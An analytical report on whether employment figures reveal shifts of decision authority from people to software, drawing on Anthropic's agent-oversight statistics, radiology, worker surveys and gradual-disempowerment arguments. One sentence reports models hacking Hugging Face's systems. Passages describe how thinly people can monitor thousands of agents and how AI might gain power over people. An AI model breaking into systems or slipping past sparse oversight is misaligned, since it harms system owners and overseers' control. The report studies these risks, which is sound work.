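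Supervision during coding is also changing. Anthropic research reproduced on CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community* page found that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in over 40% of sessions, and they interrupted the tool more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, experienced users change from a gate to a switch, and the more frequent interruptions suggest that some of them do use the switch.

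### Anthropic's 26%

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where it works with no person involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

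Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above. Anthropic reported no level 5 (fully autonomous) work in any area it measured.

A person supervises every task in the 26%, so it is not an automated share in the sense used for Cigna's claims or Facebook's removals. The index does not record how much that person decides.

Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. Records are probably better evidence than staff opinion. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report had little evidential value because of its sample size, questions and framing. But a model that rates its own developer's work could misjudge how much of it AI led, and if Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August,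 that could explain part of the rise. Outsiders could check the ratings by having people rate a sample of the same records without seeing the model's scores. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data comparable to its employees' access, which would let them do this.

Anthropic's account of code quality has a similar weakness. For a year, its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less often, and the company treats this as a sign that the code works. A separate Claude model judges whether each session succeeded. But corrections would also fall if staff checked less, and one employee described days when things break and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

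The number of agents limits how much people can check. About 30,000 were working at once on Anthropic's main internal platform in August, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. Reviewing each one for a minute would take about 119,000 people working 400 minutes a day. Software therefore screens every action before the agent takes it. It blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them.

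### Choosing the work and stopping it

Anthropic says that people still choose the goals and that Claude remains much weaker at this. In one of its experiments, people picked an open problem in AI safety and wrote the scoring rules. Claude agents then closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked on the problem for about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. As with trading strategies, the person who writes the test has more influence over the result than anyone who approves the result.

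Another Anthropic test suggests that AI may take over some of these choices. The company selected 129 moments when a researcher's next step had led a session off course, and asked its models to suggest an alternative. A Claude judge preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's step had been strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Researchers who could tell the two situations apart would benefit from the advice without giving up control, but the test does not measure whether they can.

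Executives can evidently halt the work. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the pause came after the break-in, so it does not show that people can stop an agent in time.

Competition also limits the power to stop. Anthropic says it could pause on its own immediately, but this would mainly change which company was ahead. It expects it would slow down if rivals verifiably did the same. So a company's executives have the formal right to stop, but in practice their freedom to use it depends partly on other companies.

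### The combination that fits so far

On the evidence up to mid-2026, the total number of software development jobs has not fallen and has probably grown a little. This places the occupation in the top row of the four combinations, but with only moderate confidence, because the payroll sample omits contractors and new firms and the totals hide losses among young developers. Those losses could affect human authority later, since today's junior developers are the ones who would learn to review code.

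Which column fits depends on the decision. For writing code and approving changes, the evidence favors the right-hand column, in which people lose authority while headcount rises. That evidence is fairly strong for writing code. For approving changes, it is strong at the company that He and colleagues studied but mixed elsewhere, and nobody has yet measured how much real authority the remaining reviewers have. The left-hand column fits better for choosing goals and stopping releases, but that judgment rests mostly on the AI companies' own statements and on a few occasions when they halted their work.

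## Radiology, worker surveys and how common opposite movement is

Content moderation, stock trading and mortgage lending are useful examples because jobs and human decision authority moved in opposite directions in each of them, at least for some years. Since they were chosen for this, they can't show how common opposite movement is. Someone looking for examples could find the same five whether it occurred in 10 of a country's 200 largest occupations or in 100. The cases do show that opposite movement happens, and they help explain how. Some also include years without it. During the recent cuts in content moderation, for example, jobs and the human share of decisions fell together.

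Radiology is a useful comparison because many people expected software to displace radiologists, and so far it has not. Surveys that ask workers in every occupation how much say they have over their work are more useful, because they include occupations regardless of their results.

### Radiologists and 1,104 AI products

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", according to Dark Daily. The US market then had 25 AI products for radiology, according to Issue Number One's *AI Promised Productivity Gains for Radiologists. Reality Is Far More Complicated* (2026). By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorized 1,104 such products. They made up 76% of the AI medical devices on its list, according to RT Medical's *Radiology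 Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI*.

The number of radiologists grew over roughly the same period. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a 12% rise between 2010 and 2022. This was slightly faster than population growth, so the number of radiologists per 100,000 people rose from 11.1 to 11.5. WFTV, a Florida television station, cites a 2025 study that counted about 37,500 radiologists and projected 47,000 by 2055.

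These headcounts don't capture the effect of the newest products, so training posts are a better guide to what hospitals now expect. According to RT Medical's *Match Day 2026*, US programs offered 1,241 first-year posts in diagnostic radiology in 2026, up from 1,132 in 2022, and filled 97.6% of them. Applicants fell 14% from their 2023 peak, to 1,741, so medical students may be more worried about the future than hospitals are.

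Dark Daily describes products that flag signs of disease, reorder the list of scans waiting to be read and draft reports. In a typical US hospital, authority looks roughly like this:

| Decision | Kind | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which products a company may sell, and for what use | Rule-setting | The FDA |
| Which products to use | Rule-setting | The hospital |
| Which scan to read first | Case decision | Often software, though a radiologist can open any scan |
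| What the scan shows | Case decision | The radiologist who signs the report |

The third row matters because if software misses a stroke and leaves the scan at the bottom of the list, a radiologist may diagnose the stroke correctly but too late to help.

The fourth row describes formal authority, and the evidence about real authority is thinner. Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarizes a 2025 article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, reports that only 48% of radiologists use AI, so the other 52% can hardly have given up authority to it. For those who do use it, the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests that experience only partly protects against wrong suggestions. Radiology therefore belongs in the top left of the four combinations, where jobs grow and people keep authority, but the results of a planted-error test in working hospitals could change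 that.

### Why radiologists kept both

Radiologists kept their jobs and their authority for different reasons. Demand explains much of the job growth. *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change*, from the radiologists' professional society, RSNA, lists an aging and sicker population that needs more scans and more complex ones, along with early retirements and too few federally funded training posts. Faster reading would also save only limited labor, because radiologists spend just 36% of their time interpreting images. If software halved that time, it would save 18% of their working hours, and a 22% increase in work would use up the saving.

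Law, liability and payment do more to explain who decides. US rules require a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. A doctor who signs a report can be sued over it, and a hospital that removed the doctor would probably take on more of that risk itself. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, generally pays for a doctor's interpretation of a scan. Accuracy also matters, and according to Slashdot it can fall by up to 20 percentage points when a model is used outside the hospital that supplied its data. Some companies are not trying to replace the doctor. The founder of Qure.ai, whose products are used in more than 2,100 US hospitals, told Issue Number One that its value was "more about early diagnosis than reducing workload".

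Regulators can change these rules and have already allowed some software to work alone. In 2018 the FDA authorized a system that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic disease without a doctor reading them. In 2022 ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification to report chest X-rays on its own when it finds nothing abnormal.

If hospitals adopted such products widely, the number of radiologists and the number of authorized products would not show it. The share of reports that no radiologist has opened would. According to WFTV's figures, imaging will grow by up to 27% by 2055. At 27% growth, software could report about 21% of all scans alone (1 − 1 ÷ 1.27) while radiologists read as many as before. A substantial rise in the share of unopened reports would move radiology toward the pattern that content moderation followed in its growth years.

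### Thirty years of asking British workers

Since 1992, the UK Skills and Employment Survey has asked employees how much influence they have over how hard they work, which tasks they do, how they do them and the quality standards they work to. The survey's term for this influence is *task discretion*. *What is Happening to Participation at Work*, by Gallie, Felstead and colleagues, describes the scoring. Each answer scores from one to four points, where four means "a great deal" of influence, and employees whose average across the four answers rounds to four have high discretion.

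The share of workers with high discretion fell from 62% in 1992 to 34% in 2024, according to an article by Gallie for the IPA, a British organization that promotes employee involvement. The employment figures below are rounded totals from the official Labour Force Survey.

| Year | Employees with high discretion | People in work in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 62% | About 26 million |
| 2012 | 44% | About 30 million |
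| 2024 | 34% | About 34 million |

Employment grew by about 30% while the share of workers with high discretion fell by nearly half. Discretion fell sharply between 1992 and 2001, stayed level until 2012 and then fell again, while employment grew in all three periods.

AI cannot explain most of the fall, since much of it happened in the 1990s. Even in the latest survey, only 20% of workers used software that incorporates AI, according to Henseke, Davies and colleagues, in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption*.

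Employees did not recover this influence through teams or consultation. In 2024, 62% of employees worked in teams, up from 43% in 2001, but the share in teams with significant influence over their tasks fell from 22% in 2017 to 15% in 2024. While 74% of employees said their employer held meetings where they could express views, only 28% thought they had significant influence over decisions affecting their work, a gap that resembles the one between formal and real authority.

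The decline between 2017 and 2024 affected both skilled and unskilled employees, and was particularly large among associate professionals (such as technicians) and in caring and sales jobs. Caring jobs would be a good place to look for opposite movement, because an aging population needs more of them.

The headline figure could fall sharply even if many employees near the threshold lost only a little discretion. An employee who answers "a great deal" twice and "a fair amount" twice averages 3.5, which presumably rounds up to high discretion. If one "a great deal" becomes "a fair amount", the average is 3.25 and the employee drops out of the group. Only 32% of the people selected in 2024 took part, which is another reason for caution about the size of the fall. But the sample of 2,824 employees aged 20 to 60 is large enough that chance alone would not produce a ten-point fall since 2012.

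### The European survey and its misleading index

The European Working Conditions Survey seems at first to contradict the British one. Eurofound (2025) reports on interviews with 36,644 workers in 35 countries in 2024. Its "skills and discretion" index for the EU rose from just over 50 in 2010 to just over 60 in 2024, on a scale of 0 to 100.

The index combines discretion with training, learning and computer use, the last three of which have increased. Workers have become less able to apply their own ideas and to influence how their organization works. The EU workforce continued to grow, according to Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*. The index alone would therefore suggest that jobs and discretion rose together, but workers' answers to the individual questions about ideas and influence suggest that they moved in opposite directions.

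The three questions closest to the British ones ask whether workers can choose the order, methods and speed of their work. Eurofound changed the answer scale for these questions, so the 2024 answers cannot be compared with earlier ones. This leaves Europe without an up-to-date trend on the most relevant questions.

Research on the earlier waves gives a more favorable picture. Lopes and Calapez (2021), in *Job polarisation*, measured job control in 22 European countries in 2005 and 2015. Their index rose in many occupations in the UK and Ireland, tended to fall in the Nordic countries and hardly changed in Eastern Europe. The British survey found no rise in task discretion over roughly those years. The results probably differ because Lopes and Calapez also counted complex tasks and learning new things, which can increase while someone else decides how the work is done. They set aside their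 2010 results as highly atypical, probably because of the financial crisis, which shows why the choice of dates matters.

Computers do not seem to reduce discretion in general. Janíčko and Krčková (2019), in *Work Autonomy at Different Occupational Skill Levels*, found that using information technology increased autonomy in eleven EU countries, whatever the skill level of the occupation. Menon, Salvatori and Zwysen (2018) also found that computer use had a sizeable positive effect on discretion, and concluded that the moderate decline in job quality in 15 EU countries between 1995 and 2015 happened despite computers. This is a serious objection to blaming technology for the British trend. But the studies cover a period when most computers helped workers carry out decisions, so their findings may have little bearing on software that makes the decisions.

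### Job figures that pointed the wrong way

Changes in the mix of occupations can mislead even when the job counts are accurate. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work* compares the change in the average level of routine that workers reported in 15 EU countries between 1995 and 2015 with the change that would have occurred if only the mix of occupations had shifted.

| Measure, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Expected from the change in occupations | Reported by workers | Implied change within jobs |
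|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive tasks | −1.5 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Standardized work | −1.0 | +5.8 | +6.8 |

The last column is the second column minus the first. In an invented example, half of all workers are clerks, whose work scores 80 for routine, and half are managers, whose work scores 30, so the average is 55. If the clerks' share falls to 40%, the average falls to 50. But if the clerks' score also rises to 85 and the managers' to 40, the average rises to 58. Someone who looked only at the job shares would report a decline in routine.

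Standardized work here means work subject to numerical targets and precise quality standards. Such standards usually limit a worker's discretion, so the measure is a reasonable but indirect sign that authority moved to whoever set them. Managers and professionals were among the groups reporting the largest increases in routine. Bisello, Peruffo and colleagues (2019) later found the same opposing trends for routine work, and a version of their study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal as *Routinization of work processes, de-routinization of job structures* (Fernández-Macías, Bisello and colleagues, 2023).

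These results cover many occupations that were not chosen to illustrate the point, so they are better evidence than the sector cases of how far job figures can mislead. However, the average changes are small and do not show which occupations grew while their workers lost discretion.

### Who gained what workers lost

Discretion surveys record only the worker's own say, so they cannot distinguish between a loss to software and a loss to another person. Consider a care worker who used to plan her own visits:

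| Who plans the visits now | Her answer to the survey | Human authority over the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Less influence | Unchanged, but held by someone else |
| An agency's staff, under a contract | Less influence | Unchanged, but outside her employer |
| Software that her manager rarely overrides | Less influence | Probably lower |

If care jobs were growing, only the last row would count as opposite movement, because the term concerns human authority, not the authority of particular workers. The British figures could therefore reflect stricter management more than automation. Eurofound reports that only a minority of workers describe computer-based task allocation, scheduling or monitoring, although the share varies greatly between sectors.

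The surveys also exclude some of the people who matter most. The British trend covers only employees, not self-employed people, and a national survey misses the vendors' staff who review posts in other countries. The British survey interviews people who are currently in work, so it can record how much discretion Goldman's two remaining traders have, but not how much the 598 who left had. If the people who leave had less discretion than those who stay, average discretion rises even though nobody has gained any.

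Finally, workers who have influence over their tasks may have little influence over the outcomes of their work. A Cigna doctor could truthfully report great influence over how fast she works while the software determines which claims she refuses.

### The test across occupations

No published study appears to relate employment growth to changes in discretion occupation by occupation. The closest is Freeman, Ganguli and Handel's *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (2020), which follows US occupations from 2005 to 2015. It finds "only weak relationships" between changes in an occupation's employment and its automatability, repetitiveness and other attributes. Its data come from O*NET, a US government database in which workers rate their own jobs. The ratings cover 170 characteristics, according to another version of the paper.

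Two of these, how unstructured the work is and how much freedom workers have to make decisions, are close to discretion. In an appendix by Freeman and colleagues, the average rating for unstructured work barely changed, from 3.856 to 3.867. The summary of their findings does not single out either rating. The claim is about whether jobs and authority change together, so even a weak relationship between discretion and later job growth would answer a slightly different question.

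The same data could answer that question. For each occupation, an analyst would need:

- headcount at two dates about ten years apart, including the self-employed
- the average rating for freedom to make decisions at the same dates
- a record of who gained any authority that workers lost

The first two would give a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. If job figures were a good proxy for discretion, occupations with above-average job growth would usually have above-average changes in discretion too. When both changes follow a normal distribution, the share of occupations in which they fall on the same side of the average is:

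1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

| Correlation | Occupations where both are above average or both below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

Even at 0.8, which social scientists would consider very strong, job growth would be misleading about one occupation in five.

Sampling error is a practical obstacle. If the 2,824 employees in the British survey were split into 25 equal occupational groups, each group would have about 113 people. The margin of error on a change between two surveys would then be about 12 percentage points, which is larger than the entire national fall since 2012. Pooling the roughly 27,000 EU workers in the European survey and dividing them into 40 groups would cut the margin to about five points. Eurofound said on its website that the individual records for 2024 were due by mid-February 2026, so researchers may already be able to try this with the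 questions that have not changed. The *Autumn Skills Bulletin* from SOLAS, the Irish training agency, shows that the EU's much larger Labour Force Survey has also asked about autonomy, but measuring a trend requires the same question at two dates.

Noisy data would make the correlation between job growth and changes in discretion look weaker than it is. If survey noise accounts for 60% of the measured variation in discretion changes and 10% of that in job growth, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.48 (0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9)). An analyst who did not correct for noise would wrongly take the weak correlation as support for the claim that job figures are poor evidence of changes in discretion.

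The third item on the list requires more work, because no survey records who gained authority. The analyst could draw 30 occupations at random and apply the four measurement steps to each. If 10 showed opposite movement, the true share would probably be between 17% and 53%. If only one did, the true share would probably be below 17%.

The second result, together with a corrected correlation of 0.9 or more, would count strongly against the claim. Job figures would then be a reasonable first guide to authority, and content moderation would be an exception. A strongly negative correlation would also count against the claim, because an analyst could infer that authority had moved in the opposite direction from jobs. The claim holds only if the correlation stays weak after the correction or the random sample contains many exceptions.

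## What job trends can and cannot show about disempowerment

Even a strong correlation between jobs and discretion across all occupations would not show whether people had lost power, because writers use "disempowerment" for at least three different losses. Workers in a sector may lose their say over the work, people in general may lose decisions to machines, and the public may lose influence to the few who own or direct the machines. A sector can show one of these losses without the others, so an analyst has to assess each separately.

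### Who lost their say, and to whom

In *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto (2026) argue that the technology industry's plans for an AI-driven economy depend on displacing workers while companies strengthen their own power. A care worker whose manager takes over the planning of her visits has lost power to her employer in this sense, whether or not software is involved.

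Kulveit and colleagues note that the debate often focuses on AI concentrating power in a small group of people. They are more concerned with AI systems themselves, which they argue could also gain a great deal of power at the expense of people generally. The care worker's case would not count for them, because her manager is a person.

The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* focuses on what the public loses. It cites more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice, and concludes that such systems concentrate power among the organizations that use them and that the people affected are less able to contest the results.

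| Who may have lost their say | Content moderation | Stock trading desks |
|---|---|---|
| The sector's workers | Partly: reviewers always applied written rules, but software now settles most of the removals | Yes: most traders lost both their decisions and their jobs |
| People in general, to machines | Yes for most removals, no for the rules | Yes for carrying out trades, no for clients' choices and firms' limits |
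| The public, to a few people | A few executives control the rules, but they did so before the software | Little sign of it |

Meta's executives already decided what users could post when human reviewers applied the rules, so software did not take that power from the public. But it may have made the power easier to use. Thousands of reviewers once had to apply a new rule, and they could misread it, resist it or describe it to journalists. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about police and soldiers, who can question or refuse an order.

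The public never decided how banks' trading desks carried out orders. Clients still choose which shares to buy, and US regulators gained some influence when they adopted the market access rule in 2010. Ownership of trading firms may have become more concentrated over the same years, but we can't tell that from the number of traders.

### The same change with opposite job trends

In both moderation and trading, software took over most decisions on individual cases, while a few people kept control of the rules. The workforce grew for several years in moderation but shrank in trading. If the change in authority really was the same in both sectors, the direction of the job trend is a poor guide to how authority changed.

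The comparison works well for case decisions. In both sectors, people kept deciding many of the harder or more valuable cases for years, such as posts inciting violence on Facebook and unusually large orders at banks. Control over the rules hardly changed in either sector, since managers already set them before the software arrived.

Goldman's traders, however, had more authority to lose than Facebook's reviewers, because the traders had used their own judgment in deciding cases and the reviewers had applied written rules. Moving a decision to software therefore probably removed more human judgment in trading than in moderation.

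The sectors may differ most in people's ability to stop a faulty system. A faulty trading program can lose the firm's own money within minutes, and regulators require firms to be able to cancel its orders. A faulty moderation system mainly harms users, so a platform has less reason to notice quickly. Knight Capital's losses show that a strong incentive does not ensure a quick stop, and there is too little evidence about Meta to say how fast its staff could halt a faulty system.

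Comparing TikTok with itself over time avoids many of these differences. The share of its EU removals made by humans kept falling, first while the number of moderators rose slightly and then while that number fell sharply.

One objection is that moderation and trading may be following the same path at different times. At Goldman, too, many traders may have kept their jobs for a time after software took over much of their work. If sectors usually develop this way, job figures follow human authority, but some years late. They would help date a change afterwards but would be of little use for telling whether people still make the decisions today. Mortgage lending is evidence against a regular delay, because its jobs rose and fell with the housing market while software kept judging applications.

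### How far job growth should change an estimate

Evidence is useful if it appears much more often when a claim is true than when it is false. Suppose an analyst, before looking at any data, sees a 30% chance that authority in some sector has moved from people to software. Among 1,000 such sectors, the analyst would expect authority to have moved in 300 and stayed with people in 700.

The analyst then checks whether jobs grew in each sector and whether review times were very short. In this invented example, jobs grew in 50% of the sectors where authority moved and 60% of those where it did not. Review times were very short in 80% of the sectors where authority moved and 10% of the others.

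| What the analyst finds | Sectors where authority moved | Sectors where it did not | Chance that it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs grew | 150 | 420 | 26% |
| Jobs did not grow | 150 | 280 | 35% |
| Very short reviews | 240 | 70 | 77% |
| No very short reviews | 60 | 630 | 9% |

The last column is the second column divided by the sum of the second and third. Job growth lowers the estimate from 30% to about 26%, and a lack of growth raises it only to 35%. Short reviews raise it to about 77%, and a lack of short reviews lowers it to 9%.

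How strongly a sign indicates that authority moved depends on the ratio between how often it appears in sectors where authority moved and how often it appears in other sectors. For job growth the ratio is 50 to 60, which is close to one. For short reviews it is eight to one. Even if jobs grew in 95% of the sectors where authority moved, that would not be evidence of the move if they also grew in 95% of the others.

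An analyst can combine review times with job figures. If the two are independent within each group of sectors, the chance of disempowerment is 74% in a sector with short reviews and job growth, and 81% in one with short reviews and no job growth. The job figures therefore add little once the analyst knows the review times. In practice the two are not independent, because faster reviews reduce the number of workers a company needs.

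The result is sensitive to the figures for review times. Reviewers can judge some cases, such as obvious spam, properly in two seconds. If very short reviews also appeared in 40% of the sectors where people kept authority, finding them would raise the estimate only to 46%. A planted-error test would be better evidence, because it measures whether fast reviewers catch mistakes. Nobody knows the true rates for job growth either. Nobody has yet done the study of occupations that would measure them, and they could be much further apart than 50% and 60%.

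### When job figures would be informative

Job figures would be stronger evidence in activities where the number of cases is nearly fixed. A tax office receives roughly one return per taxpayer, and an examination board marks one script per candidate. Automation there cannot create many new cases, so it will usually cut jobs. Suppose an analyst puts the probability that authority moved in a sector at 30%. If jobs grew in only 10% of the sectors where authority moved and in 60% of the others, job growth would lower that estimate to about 7%. A lack of growth would raise it only to 49%, since jobs can disappear for many other reasons.

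Where the number of cases does change, the analyst can divide the workforce's time by it:

Human time per case = (headcount × minutes one worker supplies) ÷ number of cases

This uses the same quantities as the headcount formula, with the share sent to people and the minutes per review combined into one number. For the invented posts and orders from the beginning of the report, it gives:

| Invented example | Headcount | Cases a day | Human time per case |
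|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, before | 12,500 | 10 million | 30 seconds |
| Posts, after | 25,000 | 100 million | 6 seconds |
| Orders, before | 5,000 | 1 million | 2 minutes |
| Orders, after | 500 | 100 million | 0.12 seconds |

Jobs doubled in one example and fell by 90% in the other, but human time per case fell in both. Human time per case falls when software settles more cases alone or when reviewers spend less time on each case, so a company cannot hide a drop in human attention by keeping a person nominally in charge of every decision.

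Average human time per case is an imperfect measure of human authority. Better tools can shorten a review without making it worse, and the average counts a spam post and a death threat equally. The measure also depends on counting cases consistently. For example, the unexplained jump in TikTok's reported removals would make its human time per removal appear to fall sharply whether or not its moderators' authority changed.

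A headcount of zero would be conclusive evidence of disempowerment if it covered everyone, including the engineers and managers who set the rules and can stop the system. Real sectors, such as share trading, are far from that point.

### Labor as leverage

Another argument for tracking jobs is that people's labor is a source of their power. If that is right, job losses are a cause of disempowerment, even when they don't show who makes decisions. An analyst who ignored them would miss the damage as it happened.

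Citing the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments' dependence on their citizens for taxes, work and military service helped to make institutions more inclusive. A state that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or stand aside during an uprising. If AI systems do the work and run the surveillance, and taxes on their owners' profits fund the state, rulers lose these reasons to take the public's interests into account.

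If wage taxes provide half of a state's revenue, a general strike that stops all wages for a month costs the state about 4% of its annual revenue in lost wage taxes. If they provide only a tenth, the same strike costs less than 1%. The state then has much less reason to fear a strike, even though the right to strike has not changed.

Drago and Laine (2025) make the related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring a return, usually as taxes or profits, and they can affect whether the powerful keep their position. Their model is the rentier state, which lives on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes, so it gains little from educating its citizens. In their account, after AI has replaced most work, parents may still want human teachers for their children, but nobody with money will have an incentive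 to fund the schools.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace. This could happen before the jobs disappear, and it would leave fewer people able to take back control of the work. In the posts example, software settled 5 million posts a day before automation spread, and people could have taken these over if the company had doubled its 12,500 reviewers. Afterward software settled 90 million a day, and taking these over would have required 225,000 more reviewers, nine times as many as the company had. The company had become less able to replace the software even though its workforce had grown.

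Each of these changes could speed up the others. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Governments could respond by paying people an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Generous redistribution might therefore protect people's living standards without protecting their influence.

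### How much of the leverage argument survives

The leverage argument concerns a whole economy and doesn't establish who makes the decisions in each sector. Goldman's desk lost 598 traders out of a US workforce of about 160 million, which left the public's bargaining power almost unchanged. National employment can also stay high while software takes over decisions in one sector after another, as it took over decisions on mortgage applications during the housing boom. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right about labor, judging a sector therefore requires other evidence.

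Even across a whole economy, leverage depends on which jobs people hold. Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that people could lose their power at full employment. If AI ran the factories and trucks while people worked as therapists, fitness instructors and craft brewers, a strike would stop nothing essential. In his account, a group has power if it can coordinate and can use either violence or the withdrawal of work against the state. About 80% of France's economy is in services, yet the country can still come to a halt when the remaining workers strike. On this view, an analyst should watch employment in ports, power stations, police forces and armies, because total employment could stay high while people lost the jobs that give them leverage.

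Borretti also offers a possible counterexample to his own argument. Retired people in Western countries mostly have no jobs, but they are politically powerful. They may keep this power only because working people and officials want the present system to continue. Still, they show that a group can keep its influence for decades without jobs, as long as voting, savings and institutions last.

The comparison with oil states has mixed support. Drago and Laine compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of about $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists whose work they draw on, explain such differences partly by whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers can withdraw concessions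 once the threat passes, and that AI surveillance would help them detect a new one early. Norway avoided the problem because it had a strong democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Ross (2015) reviews the evidence and rejects the objection that some other cause explains the link between oil and weaker democracy, though he notes that almost all the research is observational. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) reports large differences between regions and substantial evidence against the theory. A paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution finds that newer work does not support any law-like link between oil and authoritarian rule. The cautious reading is that when governments no longer need taxpayers, bad government becomes more likely where institutions are already weak. How AI would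 affect an established democracy remains uncertain.

Another reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author describes as rough notes, accepts that people will lose their wages but argues that the income would go to the owners of capital, who are also people. Power would then concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials. The essay estimates that scenarios in which all people lose power, even though developers have made AI do what they intend, are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could leave people better off and even increase their effective control.

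Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the Industrial Revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example suggests that owning assets may not be enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example is better evidence for a change of elite than for a transfer of power to machines. A falling labor share can't distinguish between these outcomes, because it would look the same whether power went to AI systems or to a small group of executives.

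Rising wages could also be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that the outcome depends on whether the difficulty of useful tasks has an upper limit. AI eventually does all the tasks if there is a limit, but some always remain for people if there isn't. She adds that high wages encourage automation, so the labor share might fall even without a limit.

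The trend in labor's share of income depends on which data are used. The figure of about 60% for over a century that Kulveit and colleagues cite comes from a long-run international dataset. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses a US Bureau of Labor Statistics series that has fallen by about 19% since its peak in 1960, which would take a share of 65% down to about 53%. The paper attributes the decline first to globalization and automation and later to the rise of very large, highly profitable firms. Most of the decline happened before modern AI, and it does not show whether software or managers gained control.

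These replies limit the argument but do not refute it. A small change in the labor share is weak evidence of disempowerment, but a collapse would be strong evidence. Suppose the labor share halved in 40% of economies where people had lost their influence and in only 2% of those where they had not. Seeing it halve would then raise the estimated probability that people had lost their influence from 30% to about 90%. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns that a falling labor share could threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers own little capital, even if wages rise. Economy-wide labor figures are therefore worth watching as a measure of bargaining power, alongside separate evidence about who owns capital and who makes decisions.

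### Measures proposed beside the labor share

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labor and capital, along with its part in major corporate decisions and how much it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring the proportion of widely consumed content that AI creates. For politics, they suggest measuring AI's role in legal processes and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it.

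| Measure | Whether anyone collects it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | Apparently nobody | Payments for AI also pay for engineers, chips and electricity |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Apparently nobody, across firms | Deciding who made a decision that a person signed |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Apparently nobody | Separating real spending from routine automated trades |
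| Where states get their revenue | Governments and the OECD | A healthy democracy can look like a warning |
| Harmful reliance in conversations with AI | Researchers, for one product | It covers individuals, not institutions |

The fraction of major decisions made by AI is the most relevant of these to the sector cases, and it has the same problem as the override rate. Suppose a company makes 50 major decisions in a year. Software recommends an answer in 40 of them, and executives approve 39 of those recommendations unchanged. The company could truthfully report that AI made none of the decisions, because a person signed each one, or that AI made 78% of them. To choose between these figures, someone would have to test whether the executives would have noticed a bad recommendation.

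The closest existing figures cover single activities rather than corporate decisions in general. The EU requires large platforms to report how much of their content moderation is automated, and Anthropic rates how much of its own research Claude "leads".

A simple total of unsupervised spending would mostly measure stock trading, because trading software can commit billions of dollars within an hour, as Knight Capital's did. An analyst would learn more from the largest sum that a system can commit before a person could realistically stop it.

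Drago and Laine suggest tracking where a state's revenue comes from. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would treat a move toward the oil states' pattern as a sign that their "curse" is taking hold. The data already exist, but the measure would also flag Norway, which they call a success, so it needs to be paired with evidence about the quality of institutions.

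*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, from the US research organization RAND, recommends tracking how many people belong to "decisive coalitions", groups whose agreement is enough to settle an outcome. RAND also suggests minimum levels of human participation in areas such as military operations and critical infrastructure.

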